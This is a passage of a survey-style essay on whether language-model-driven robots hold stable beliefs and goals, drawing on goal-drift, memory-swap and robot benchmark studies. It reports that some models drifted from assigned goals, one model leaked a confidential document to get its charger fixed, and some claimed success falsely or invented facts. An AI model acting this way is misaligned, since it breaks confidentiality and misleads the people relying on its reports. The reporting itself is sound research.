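The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models showed no drift or almost none over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The instructions still called for profit, yet Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. A hospital could create the same situation by upgrading its robot's language model mid-shift. If the old model had begun tidying chairs instead of delivering pills, the log given to the new model would contain hours of chair-tidying, and the new model might continue it.

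Models can also keep pursuing an old goal after their instructions change. In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit. With extended reasoning, Claude switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Qwen3-235B had also drifted from a goal it should have kept. In both cases, it followed the pattern of the earlier record rather than its current instructions.

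Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini often left money in the wrong stocks until the prompt specified that the budget included stocks it already held. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, models were assigned the goal of putting insured patients first, but were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models returned to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Many people would think better of a model that gave in to this pressure, so a low drift score measures only how closely a model follows its instructions.

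An embodied agent usually has its instruction in the prompt at every decision, which makes the goal easier to keep. But intentions it forms along the way may not be written anywhere. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models keep to an unstated goal over many turns of conversation, and argues that current models often lack the stable internal representations this requires. If a robot decides to check the fourth drawer after the second, it should write the plan down.

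### How much stability is enough?

People are inconsistent too. Their answers depend on wording, and the same person may give two different estimates of the same quantity a few weeks apart. Smolin and Wilder argue that people show all the contradictions researchers find in language models, and that nobody can perfectly turn a vague belief into a number or an action. People still have beliefs, so belief can't require perfect consistency.

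The reply is correct, but it shows only that beliefs don't have to be perfectly stable. People's beliefs are stable enough to help others predict what they will do. If a nurse tells a colleague that the pills are in the second drawer, the colleague can predict where the nurse will go to get them, what she will tell the doctor and what will surprise her. The robot's beliefs should meet the same standard. Attributing them to it should make its behaviour easier to predict, including in situations where nobody has tested it.

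Smolin and Wilder tested whether the link between a model's beliefs and its decisions holds across subjects. They learned how decisions depended on beliefs in two of three subjects, such as kidney disease and the game Werewolf, and used the result to predict decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate, even when the researchers also posed the decision in a way they had not used in the first two. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably. Attributing a belief to a weaker model therefore saves an observer little work, because the observer would still have to study each new situation separately.

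How accurate the predictions have to be depends on their use. Suppose there are four drawers and the robot goes to the one it has named 90% of the time. A nurse guessing which drawer it will go to would be right only 25% of the time, so asking the robot helps her a lot. But if it makes 50 deliveries a night with no one watching, it can be expected to go to the wrong drawer about five times, and the hospital may reasonably refuse to rely on it.

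The pattern of the robot's failures matters as much as their number. If it fails at random, nobody can predict which trips will go wrong. But when it fails only after a visitor has argued with it, the nurse can still predict what it will do. She can say that it believes the pills are in the second drawer but is easily talked out of it, as we say of some people. If it named a different drawer each time someone rephrased the question, she couldn't say that it had any belief about where the pills are.

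## Are the beliefs and goals the robot's own?

Schwitzgebel expects talk about what language models believe* to become more useful once they run robots, because robots with the same model will know different things. One may have scanned the room behind a closed door while another hasn't. A nurse would have good reason to ask the robot on her own ward about the pills, even if the robot on the next ward has the same weights.

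An idiosyncratic belief or goal comes from a robot's own history, so a copy without that history would lack it. Two robots can have idiosyncratic beliefs with the same content. If both saw a nurse put the pills in the second drawer, each robot's belief that the pills are there is idiosyncratic, because neither robot would believe this if it had been elsewhere at the time.

### Training, instructions and history

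Training gives every copy of the model the same habits and the same general knowledge, such as that pills often come in boxes. Arghal and colleagues found a tendency to move towards keys that weren't needed, which is probably one of these habits, so every copy can have a goal that nobody requested.

An instruction can give the robot both a belief and a goal, as when a nurse says, "The pills are in the second drawer. Take them to bed six." Any copy could get both from the same words. The robot's history is what it has observed and done on this ward, including old instructions that no longer apply but have left a trace in its memory.

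Most beliefs and goals depend on more than one of these sources. A robot couldn't remember which drawer the nurse used if training hadn't taught it to recognise drawers. To find out what history contributes, an experimenter has to compare robots that have the same training and instructions but different histories. The experimenter also has to repeat each trial, because even robots with the same history may behave differently.

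### Two robots in two rooms

The experimenter could send robot A through a storeroom and robot B through a kitchen, then ask each about both rooms. If each robot is accurate about the room it visited and can only guess about the other, its accurate beliefs came from its own history. If both do equally well on both rooms, they may share a memory, or they may be guessing correctly because the objects are in their usual places, like a kettle on the counter. To make guessing harder, the experimenter should hide things in odd places, such as a thermometer in the bread bin. Repeating the test with the rooms switched would show whether one robot just has a better camera.

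A case study in *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) comes close to this test. Robots A and B each travelled through about half of the same indoor space and kept an indexed record of the trip. Robot C had no record, and robot D received A's and B's records merged into one. All the robots used the same control loop. Robot C found its target in 24.1% of tasks, while robot D found it in 77.1% when the request was in words and 82.5% when it was a picture.

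The researchers present the study as an illustration rather than a benchmark, but the difference is large. The study also shows that one robot can acquire what others have learned about a place without going there. This is similar to a nurse learning from a colleague's notes, except that the nurse has to read them first.

In *VTM-Nav* (2026), the agent's own history is easier to isolate. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent's memory of each new place starts empty. After every search for an object, the agent records what it saw, where it went and how the search ended. It can't consult its memory of one place while it is in another, and nobody gives it the true locations of objects. Only this memory carries over between searches, so if the agent reliably does better on its tenth search of a building than on its first, and the searches are equally hard, the improvement must come from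 its own experience there.

### Exchanging and erasing memories

Suppose robot A watched a nurse put the pills in the second drawer on Monday, and only robot B watched her move them to the fourth on Tuesday. An engineer could swap the two robots' memories, or erase them, and then send each robot to get the pills.

| Test | What the robots do | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Robot A goes to the fourth drawer and robot B to the second | The beliefs follow the memories |
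| Exchange | Each robot goes to the same drawer as before | The beliefs depend on something else, such as weights that have changed on the ward |
| Exchange | Each robot names the new drawer but goes to the old one | Its answers and its movements depend on different records |
| Erasure | Each robot searches the drawers one by one | The erased memory held the belief |
| Erasure | Each robot still goes straight to the drawer it saw the nurse use | Another record survives somewhere in the robot |

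The engineer could check the robots' routes in the same way. If robot A favours the long corridor because of something in its memory, robot B should favour it after the exchange. But if robot A's controller has adjusted to a worn wheel that slips on the short corridor's floor, robot A may still favour the long corridor after the exchange.

A robot may also fail to use a memory it has received intact. In *MemTransfer*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave one vision-language model records of an expert's routes through a simulated warehouse. They kept the model's weights fixed and varied the form of the records. When the model started where the expert had, it succeeded in 95.3% of cases with a full transcript and in all cases with a store of past episodes. From a new starting point, both success rates fell by 48 to 49 percentage points. So if robot B got lost with robot A's memory, that wouldn't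 prove that the belief had stayed in robot A. An engineer would first need to check that robot A can use the memory from where robot B started.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports the closest published exchange. The researchers reran two saved agents, one of which had an authoritarian persona, with all four combinations of persona and memory. Replacing only the authoritarian agent's persona with the other agent's made it differ significantly from the original, and so did replacing only its memory. The differences were of similar size, 0.221 and 0.239 on the study's scale, which suggests that both an agent's history and the character it has been told to play affect what it does. The agents only wrote text, so the experiment can't show what would stay with a body.

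Erasing the memory of most of these robots should remove a great deal, because their weights don't change after training. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that rereads the same instructions every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. A hospital robot without its memory would likewise search the cabinet every morning and keep getting stuck behind the same trolley. It would still know what a drawer was and deliver the pills if a nurse told it to.

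### Can a robot learn to dislike a corridor?

Suppose robot A once got stuck behind the trolley and its trip took an hour, while robot B has never been stuck. The experimenter tells both to keep the average delivery time low and gives them the same log, in which the trolley blocked the short corridor on 4 of the last 20 mornings. Robot B takes the short corridor, which is the right choice for that goal. If robot A consistently takes the long one, its experience has changed its choice.

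That doesn't yet show a new preference, because robot A also has more evidence. Adding its bad morning to the log makes 5 blockages in 21. If it expects every blocked trip to take an hour, the short corridor takes about 17 minutes on average, compared with 10 for the long one, so avoiding the short corridor is the right way to save time.

The experimenter could therefore let both robots see that the short corridor is clear from end to end. If robot A now takes it, the bad morning changed only its expectations. If it still goes the long way, it seems to have acquired a dislike of the corridor that the shared instruction didn't remove. Erasing the memory of that morning would test whether the dislike depends on that memory. Ordering robot A to use the short corridor would be less informative, because it might obey despite the dislike, just as a nurse who hates the basement will still go there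 if the ward sister sends her.

*Shachi* (2025) tested whether experience in one setting changes an agent's choices in another. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini took part in a simulated economy or social network, then answered questions designed to reveal biases in decision-making with their memories intact. Memories of the economy made them more attached to things they already owned and less sensitive to losses. Memories of the social network made them favour their own group and immediate rewards more strongly.

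The model was the same throughout, so the memories must have caused the difference. Whether the agents acquired lasting preferences is less clear. Economists often explain people's attachment to what they own by their dislike of losing it, so it is odd that one increased in the agents while the other decreased. The memories may have affected particular answers without giving the agents a coherent new outlook. A preference for one corridor would be easier to establish, because an experimenter can test it on hundreds of trips.

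### Which part of the system has the belief?

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief", which lets us ask whose belief it is without first deciding whether it is a real one. A system has a quasi-belief that the pills are in the second drawer if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes they are there (Chalmers's definition, quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Chalmers doesn't claim that this is enough for belief, and he says quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

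Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, considers which entity has the quasi-beliefs that we notice in a conversation. The weights are a poor candidate because robots A and B have the same weights, yet one quasi-believes that the pills are in the second drawer and the other that they are in the fourth. The hardware is also a poor candidate if the model runs in a data centre, where one chip may serve both robots at once and robot A's next request may go to a different building.

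Another candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whichever machines run it. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before. A thread can continue even if the company switches to another model halfway through. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison of a thread to an online shopping cart, which can be a real thing even though it runs on machines around the world.

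In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) disagree with him about switching models. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later, and these results can include plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A different model that took over after "His hunger" couldn't use those stored results. It would have to read the text from the start and might end the line with "habit" instead. If the same model moves to another server, it recreates almost exactly the same results, including the plan. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models contains two successive minds, if it contains any.

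Suppose a robot's model has planned to try the fourth drawer next but hasn't written the plan down. If engineers upgrade the model then, the plan may be lost, but the entry "pills: second drawer" will still be in the memory file, and the new model can read it and go to that drawer. The belief about the drawer therefore belongs to something that lasts longer than the running instance that the plan belonged to.

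The best candidate for the owner of the beliefs and goals is the robot together with its memory. A conversation thread is too short if the robot starts a new one for each errand, and a memory file does nothing unless a model reads it and an arm opens the drawer. If engineers replace the model or the arm, the robot will still go to the second drawer, but if they replace the memory, it may go somewhere else. Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct answer for every purpose.

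### Is the robot only playing a part?

Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then use words like "believes" and "wants" to predict what the character will do without taking those words literally, as we do with a character in a play. This fits many odd things that models say about themselves. For example, when Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine business, Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

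Shevlin replies in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that role-play normally needs a player. We can predict what an angry character will do in an improvised scene because a real actor intends to portray anger. If nothing in the language model has beliefs or goals, it is unclear why treating it as a character predicts its behaviour so well. Shanahan and his colleagues also recognise this problem.

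The beliefs and goals may not be the robot's own, because the model may merely recombine patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The story can make sense even though no one planned it. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but suits current agents less well because they take in new information and pursue a consistent goal.

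Shevlin's reply leaves open what the player believes, and the player could be very unlike the character. But a robot has to do more than talk. An actor who plays a waiter in a working restaurant has to know where the tables are to serve the food. Similarly, a state inside the robot can function as a belief about the pills even if the robot is playing a helpful assistant.

Congdon points out that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once if someone tells it to act as a villain, and he doubts that anything so easy to reverse is a psychological state. This objection is stronger for goals than for beliefs about where things are, because a villain who wants to hide the pills needs to know which drawer they are in just as much as a nurse does.

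Research that Beckmann and Butlin review gives this some support. Gilg and colleagues found that an internal measure of how much a model favoured a task was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model had an "evil" persona, it became high for phishing. By contrast, Sturgeon and colleagues found that models could play historical figures such as Charles Darwin while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. Deeper changes of persona, which can follow from training a model on harmful examples, affect those representations more broadly.

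A character can also develop from a particular history. Some users report that a new personality, which Chalmers calls "Aura", has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin gave the model Qwen 3 32B such a conversation and asked it ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". When they altered the results it had stored while processing its own earlier replies, but left the text unchanged, it called itself a language model every time. This small, preliminary experiment suggests that a model relies partly on its own past states to stay in character.

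A simple test would be to have the hospital robot play a confused robot that thinks the pills are in the pharmacy, then interrupt the game with a real order to fetch them. If it goes to the second drawer, it kept its own belief about the pills while playing the role. If it goes to the pharmacy, the role has changed what guides its movements.

### A goal adopted on request

A goal can be one's own even if it came from someone else, so the fact that a nurse told the robot to deliver the pills doesn't show that the goal is only hers. When a hospital porter agrees to take pills to bed six because a nurse asked him to, he is then trying to get them there. If the lift is out of order, he takes the stairs. The nurse may have gone home and forgotten about the pills, so her goal can't explain why he is on the stairs.

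In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) doubt that a name invented by a language model gets its meaning from the intentions of the person who wrote the prompt, because the name would seem just as meaningful if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt. A similar argument can be made about a robot's goals. If a software fault produced the order "Take the pills to bed six", the robot would presumably set off even though nobody wanted it to, so whatever goal explains the trip must be in the robot.

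The porter has reasons to accept the request. He wants to keep his job and he may care about the patient, and he can refuse. A robot may have something similar. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman describe language models as having the general aims of being helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals the prompt adds. The general aims explain why the model accepts most orders and refuses some. The robot didn't choose the training that gave it these aims, but the porter didn't choose his upbringing either.

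A better way to compare the porter and the robot is to remove the reason for the errand. If someone tells the porter that the patient has been discharged, he will stop and ask what to do with the pills. A robot that is told this and still carries them to the empty bed has only the goal stated in the order. A robot that stops and asks is treating the delivery as a means to something else, as the porter does. Either way, any copy of the robot would have adopted the goal of delivering the pills on hearing the same order, so the goal isn't idiosyncratic in the way that a dislike of the short corridor would be if it came from getting stuck there.

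### Does a belief have to belong to only one robot?

A belief doesn't have to be unique to whoever holds it. Robot D, which inherited the records of two other robots, had no history of its own in the building, but the records guided its search, and it could in principle revise them if it found that something had moved. People share many beliefs too. Two nurses who learned the same fact from the same textbook both believe it, and neither would stop believing it if she found out she had an identical twin who believed it too.

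We need idiosyncrasy when we want to treat a robot as an individual believer. If the robot gets stuck behind the trolley, the hospital may want to know whether this robot knew the corridor was blocked. It doesn't matter that a robot two floors up had seen the trolley, unless that robot passed the information on.

*Position* (2025), a paper on whether language-model agents are normal agents, raises the problem of agents that share a model and some of their memories. It is unclear whether they are several agents or different views of one system. In practice, the hospital can decide for each belief whether the robots share it. If a nurse shows robot A that the pills have moved, and robot B then goes to the new drawer without being told, the two robots share a record of the pills. They may still keep separate records of the corridors.

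Robots may become less individual as they improve, because sharing experience has obvious advantages. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a fleet of robots can use its combined experience to update every robot. One of its examples is RoboCat, a system that learned from several kinds of robot arm and then from its own attempts at new tasks. Its success rate on unfamiliar tasks, measured after 500 demonstrations, rose from 36% to 74%. If a hospital merged its robots' memories in a similar way every night, the robots would start each morning with the same beliefs about the wards and differ only in what they had seen since.

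## How do these agents fare on real robots?

Most of the tests so far used text, pictures or simulated rooms. A physical robot can fail in many more ways, and a patient who doesn't get the pills can't tell which one happened. We can't learn much about a robot's beliefs and goals from its success rate until we know why it failed.

| Cause of failure | Example | Counts against belief? | Counts against a goal? |
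|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: it never saw the object | A box of gloves hides the pills from the camera | No, it only lacks information | No |
| Memory: it saw the object and lost it | It watched a nurse fill the second drawer, but an hour later it has no record of this | Yes, against lasting beliefs | No |
| Updating: it saw the change and ignored it | It finds the drawer empty and keeps going back | Yes, strongly | No |
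| Goal: it dropped or replaced the task | It stops to tidy chairs and never sets off again | No | Yes |
| Motor control: it knew and wanted, but could not | It reaches for the right box and drops it | No | No |

A robot that doesn't know where the pills are can still have beliefs, just as a nurse can on her first day. Motor failures can be evidence for a belief and a goal. If the gripper keeps closing just short of the pill box, something in the robot probably represents the box as being there, and the robot is still trying to get it. Failures to update on new evidence count most against the robot having beliefs, because responding to evidence is one of the main things a belief does. A single lapse isn't enough to count against it, though.

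### Six errands in an office

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at the company Andon Labs had language models run a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms. Standard software built the map and avoided obstacles. The model chose actions such as driving a short distance, going to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message. The researchers picked a simple robot so that most failures would come from the model's decisions.

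Six models tried six errands five times each in October 2025. For comparison, three people used the same tools to steer the robot from a web page, without knowing the errands or the layout of the building in advance. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| | Find the packages | Pick out the butter | Notice the person has moved | Wait for pick-up | Plan a long route | Whole errand | Average |
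|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Google trained Gemini ER 1.5 specifically for reasoning about the physical world, yet it scored lower than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six models now have successors. The samples are also small. A model that succeeded 30% of the time would fail five attempts in a row about one time in six.

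The scores of zero for noticing that someone has moved are harder to dismiss, because all 30 attempts failed. In this errand, a user asked the robot to bring him butter, but he was no longer at the desk marked on the map. The robot passed if it noticed he was gone and then either asked where he was or kept looking. This test is much like the moved-pills test, except that a person has moved instead of the pills.

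Sharrock and colleagues think the models lacked the awareness to pick up an implicit social cue, but the failure has at least three possible causes. The model may not have recognised from the camera image that the chair was empty, which would be a failure of perception. It may have recognised this but carried on as though the user were there, which would be a failure of updating. Or it may have taken "bring it to me" to mean "go to the point with my name on it", which was not the goal the user intended. The system took a picture after every movement, so an experimenter could have asked the model right away whether anyone was at the desk, and a wrong answer would suggest a failure of perception.

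A failure to wait for the user to take the butter is also ambiguous. Grok 4 announced a delivery and began to dock six seconds later. But the request was to deliver the butter and go back to charge, with no mention of waiting, and even the people sometimes failed to wait. Grok may simply have had a poor idea of what counts as a delivery.

Some failures are easier to sort:

- Memory: Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter and turned 45 degrees to the right for a better view. It then turned 90 degrees to the left twice, declared that it was lost and gave up. It was facing 135 degrees to the left of where it started, so a record of its own turns would have been enough to find the bags again.
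- Goal: Asked to pass the butter, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the line from a television cartoon and replied with a joke from the same scene instead of doing the errand.
- Motor control: In earlier trials, a model drove towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and its clumsy steering took the robot over the edge.

Success can also give a wrong impression of what a model knows. On the long route, the robot could travel at most four metres at a time, so the model had to choose stopping points. The models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls. Claude had the best score, 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues put it down to luck, because failed attempts happened to push the robot around the corner. Claude kept trying to reach the kitchen, which is some evidence of a goal, but its arrival isn't evidence that it knew the way.

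The researchers also tested whether a low battery could make the robot break a rule. They led the model to think that its charger was broken and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. The researchers suspect that it may not have understood that the document was confidential, so this may not show that charging mattered more to it than secrecy. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but told the user exactly where to find the laptop.

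During development, the charging dock broke with the robot's battery at 19%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 first recommended that someone check the dock. After repeated orders to dock, it wrote pages of mock error messages, therapy notes and a musical about docking. Newer models reacted less dramatically. The request for help is better evidence of a goal than the later talk of an existential crisis, because the request could have got the robot charged.

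### An arm, three tables and an old view

In early 2026, Lima and colleagues gave a robot longer jobs than the butter errands. They regard keeping beliefs current as the core difficulty. OpenAI's o3 model directed Mobipick, a wheeled robot with one arm, as it moved tools between three tables. The researchers describe individual runs but don't give success rates.

One task required the robot to work out in advance what it would need to know. It had to carry a box with a multimeter inside from table 3 to table 2, and it had been told not to put anything on a table it hadn't inspected. Its camera was on its arm, so if it inspected table 2 while holding the box, the multimeter would fall out. The robot inspected table 2 first, then fetched the box.

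The robot was less careful when it had to bring everything to table 2. The objects it had already delivered were taking up space, but it put the box down without looking at the table again. The box fitted only because there was still plenty of room. The robot had failed to treat its old view as out of date, although its own deliveries had changed the table. This differs from the belief inertia that Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured in simulated rooms, where agents saw a change and ignored it. Later in the same job, the robot went back to table 1 to check that nothing remained there, because some time had passed. So the model could allow for an old observation but didn't do so reliably.

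Another run tested the robot's persistence. A user asked for any tool that could drive a screw, and the robot chose a screwdriver over a power drill because it was lighter, although its instructions warned that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, so a person pressed the emergency stop. The robot detected that its arm no longer worked and waited. When the person released the stop, it tried for the screwdriver again, then switched to the drill when the user asked for that instead. It kept its goal through the interruption and changed it for a good reason, as an agent with goals should.

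The same program ran Valdemar, a farm robot, in simulation. When its battery ran low, Valdemar went to charge and then resumed its round where it had stopped. But the program checked for events only between actions, so the robot could keep driving away from the charger after its battery ran low. This delay comes from the control loop, so it would be unfair to count it as a failure of belief.

In some runs, the model generated an explanation of how to do a job but never moved the robot. Lima and colleagues added a second language model that checks the log and prompts the first to carry on with the job if it has only produced text. This helps the robot pursue its goal, but it also means the robot's persistence doesn't come from the main model alone.

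### Setting off without the facts

Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, tested whether models check what they know before they act. In their task, a ship's mechanic tells a robot that an engine is overheating. The robot helps him find the cause and then has to fetch a new thermostat. Nobody has told it what the part looks like or where it is, so it should ask. The researchers built the task in a physics simulation with a wheeled robot and validated it on a real tabletop arm.

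Six models ran ten trials each: Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 3 Pro and 3 Flash. In half the trials, the model could look up written procedures, one of which required it to know the part's features and location before moving.

| | Without procedures | With procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Set off before checking what it needed to know | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the part | 100% | 57% |
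| Chose the right kind of search | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 47% | 83% |

The invented features don't fit neatly under any of the five causes. The robot had never seen the thermostat, which is an ordinary gap in its information, but it filled the gap with made-up details and acted on them. This counts somewhat against belief, because a state that arises without any evidence isn't tracking anything. Inventing details also differs in practice from ignorance, because a robot that knows it lacks a fact can ask for it.

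Written procedures helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the procedure for fetching objects in 80% of its trials but never followed it. When diagnosing the engine, models with procedures expressed uncertainty in 93% of trials, compared with 43% for models without them, but they made up just as many facts. A robot that says "I'm not sure" may therefore not be any more careful.

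In 15 trials, the model chose a command that drove the robot along a route without stopping for the thermostat, so the model had to stop it when the thermostat came into view. The model didn't recover in any of these trials. In about a quarter of them, it claimed success without having found the thermostat. It may have falsely believed that it was finished, or it may have dropped the task, and asking it where the thermostat was would help to tell which. In others, the robot got stuck in a loop, and the researchers say the models couldn't process the images fast enough to stop it. They attribute this to the models' basic design, but it is at least partly a problem of speed.

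Oruganti and colleagues compare the models with their own system, OntoAgent, which checks a list of required facts before every step and asks a teammate for any that are missing. OntoAgent scores perfectly, but the models are scored against its behaviour, so this isn't an independent result. The researchers argue that the faults will persist as models grow, citing work that includes a study of medical reasoning and a survey of reasoning failures, but that work doesn't test this robot. The new evidence comes from one scenario, in which access to written instructions raised the completion rate by 36 percentage points.

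### Knowing what to do with clumsy hands

Models improved quickly during 2026, and much of the remaining difficulty is in motor control. According to @IT's *AIがロボット犬を自律操作 Anthropic「フィジカル・エージェンティックAIの時代に入りつつある」* (2026), Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.7 operate a commercial robot dog in June. People connected the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model quickly worked out how to use the sensors and wrote programs that mostly ran correctly on the first attempt, but it struggled to nudge a beach ball back to the starting point.

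The way a model controls a robot can matter as much as the model itself. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task when it used camera images to control the movements, compared with 30% for conventional control software. On a simpler task, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts when it had to choose from preset movements based on text descriptions. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that Astra didn't know which object to pick up.

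An experiment by Robocurve supports the same point. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright, succeeding in five attempts out of ten. The researchers then changed the control software so that Astra could adjust the speed and send several commands at once. With the same model and limit on model calls, it succeeded in all ten attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The five failures therefore probably had little to do with what Astra believed or wanted.

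Laurente-Ticong also reports a November 2026 test of nine models on a simulated humanoid. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. The models struggled mainly with grasping. When a robot moved a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

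Slowness can also make a robot seem to ignore evidence. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* quotes a researcher who thinks that Astra is too slow and reacts too little to sudden changes. Suppose a nurse moves the pill box while the model is planning a movement. The gripper will close on nothing because the robot chose the movement from an outdated image. The robot has updated its belief if its next movement goes to the new position, but not if it keeps returning to the old one after several new images.

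Developers have recognised the problem of timing. Hansen and Xu write that a robot needs accurate spatial reasoning and must also time its decisions to suit the physical world. In its July announcement of Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind (2026) describes a humanoid that can crouch, stretch and clean up a cluttered room, sometimes with the help of other robots. These abilities are impressive, but a successful demonstration doesn't help outsiders find out why a robot fails. They need records of what the robot saw and decided on the runs that went wrong.

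### Writing down what the robot doesn't know

Several of these robots acted as though they had information they lacked. One remedy is to keep a record outside the model that marks each fact as true, false or unknown. The system in *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) does this by storing, for each fact, whether the robot knows it to be true and whether the robot knows it to be false. If neither holds, the fact is unknown.

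A vision-language model, GPT-4o in the tests, fills in the record from camera images by answering questions such as "Is the drawer empty?" A conventional planning program then chooses the actions. The planner can't predict what the camera will show, so the system splits every act of looking into two imaginary actions, one for each possible result. The planner assumes the more convenient result. If the camera shows something else, the system corrects the record and plans again.

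Suppose the hospital robot's record lists all four drawers as "unknown". The planner might produce a plan in which the robot looks in the first drawer, finds the pills and delivers them. If the robot finds no pills there, the record for that drawer changes to "false" and the new plan starts with the second drawer. The robot looks only when the plan depends on an unknown fact, and it doesn't search the same drawer twice.

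Zhao and colleagues tested the system in artificial scenes made from real photographs, with ten runs per task. The other methods used GPT-4o to plan as well as to interpret the images.

| Task | With the explicit record | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Move cups that are in plain view | 100% | 100% |
| Find and remove objects from a closed drawer | 80% | 10% |
| Find sealed boxes and weigh them to see which are empty | 70% | 0% |

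The other methods sometimes repeated actions they had already tried in the same situation. With the cups, they also tended to make unnecessary checks, while the system with the record always took the shortest route to the goal. That system was less efficient with the drawer, presumably because its optimistic assumptions were often wrong.

The improvement is large, but the record may not explain all of it, because the system also had a conventional planner and the others didn't. A fairer test would give the same planner a record without the "unknown" option. The only evidence from a physical robot is a demonstration in which Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, looked into cups from above and threw away the empty ones.

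The record would also cause trouble when the pills are moved. The system assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, so a known fact never becomes unknown again. Suppose the robot searched all four drawers yesterday and found the pills only in the second. Overnight, a nurse moves them to the fourth. This morning the robot finds the second drawer empty and corrects that entry, but the record still lists the other three as having no pills. The planner can have the robot look only when a fact is unknown, so it would report that the task was impossible. Mavridis and Roy's robot avoided this problem in 2005 by lowering its confidence in an object's position while the object was out of view. If yesterday's entries similarly became "unknown" over time, the hospital robot would open the fourth drawer.
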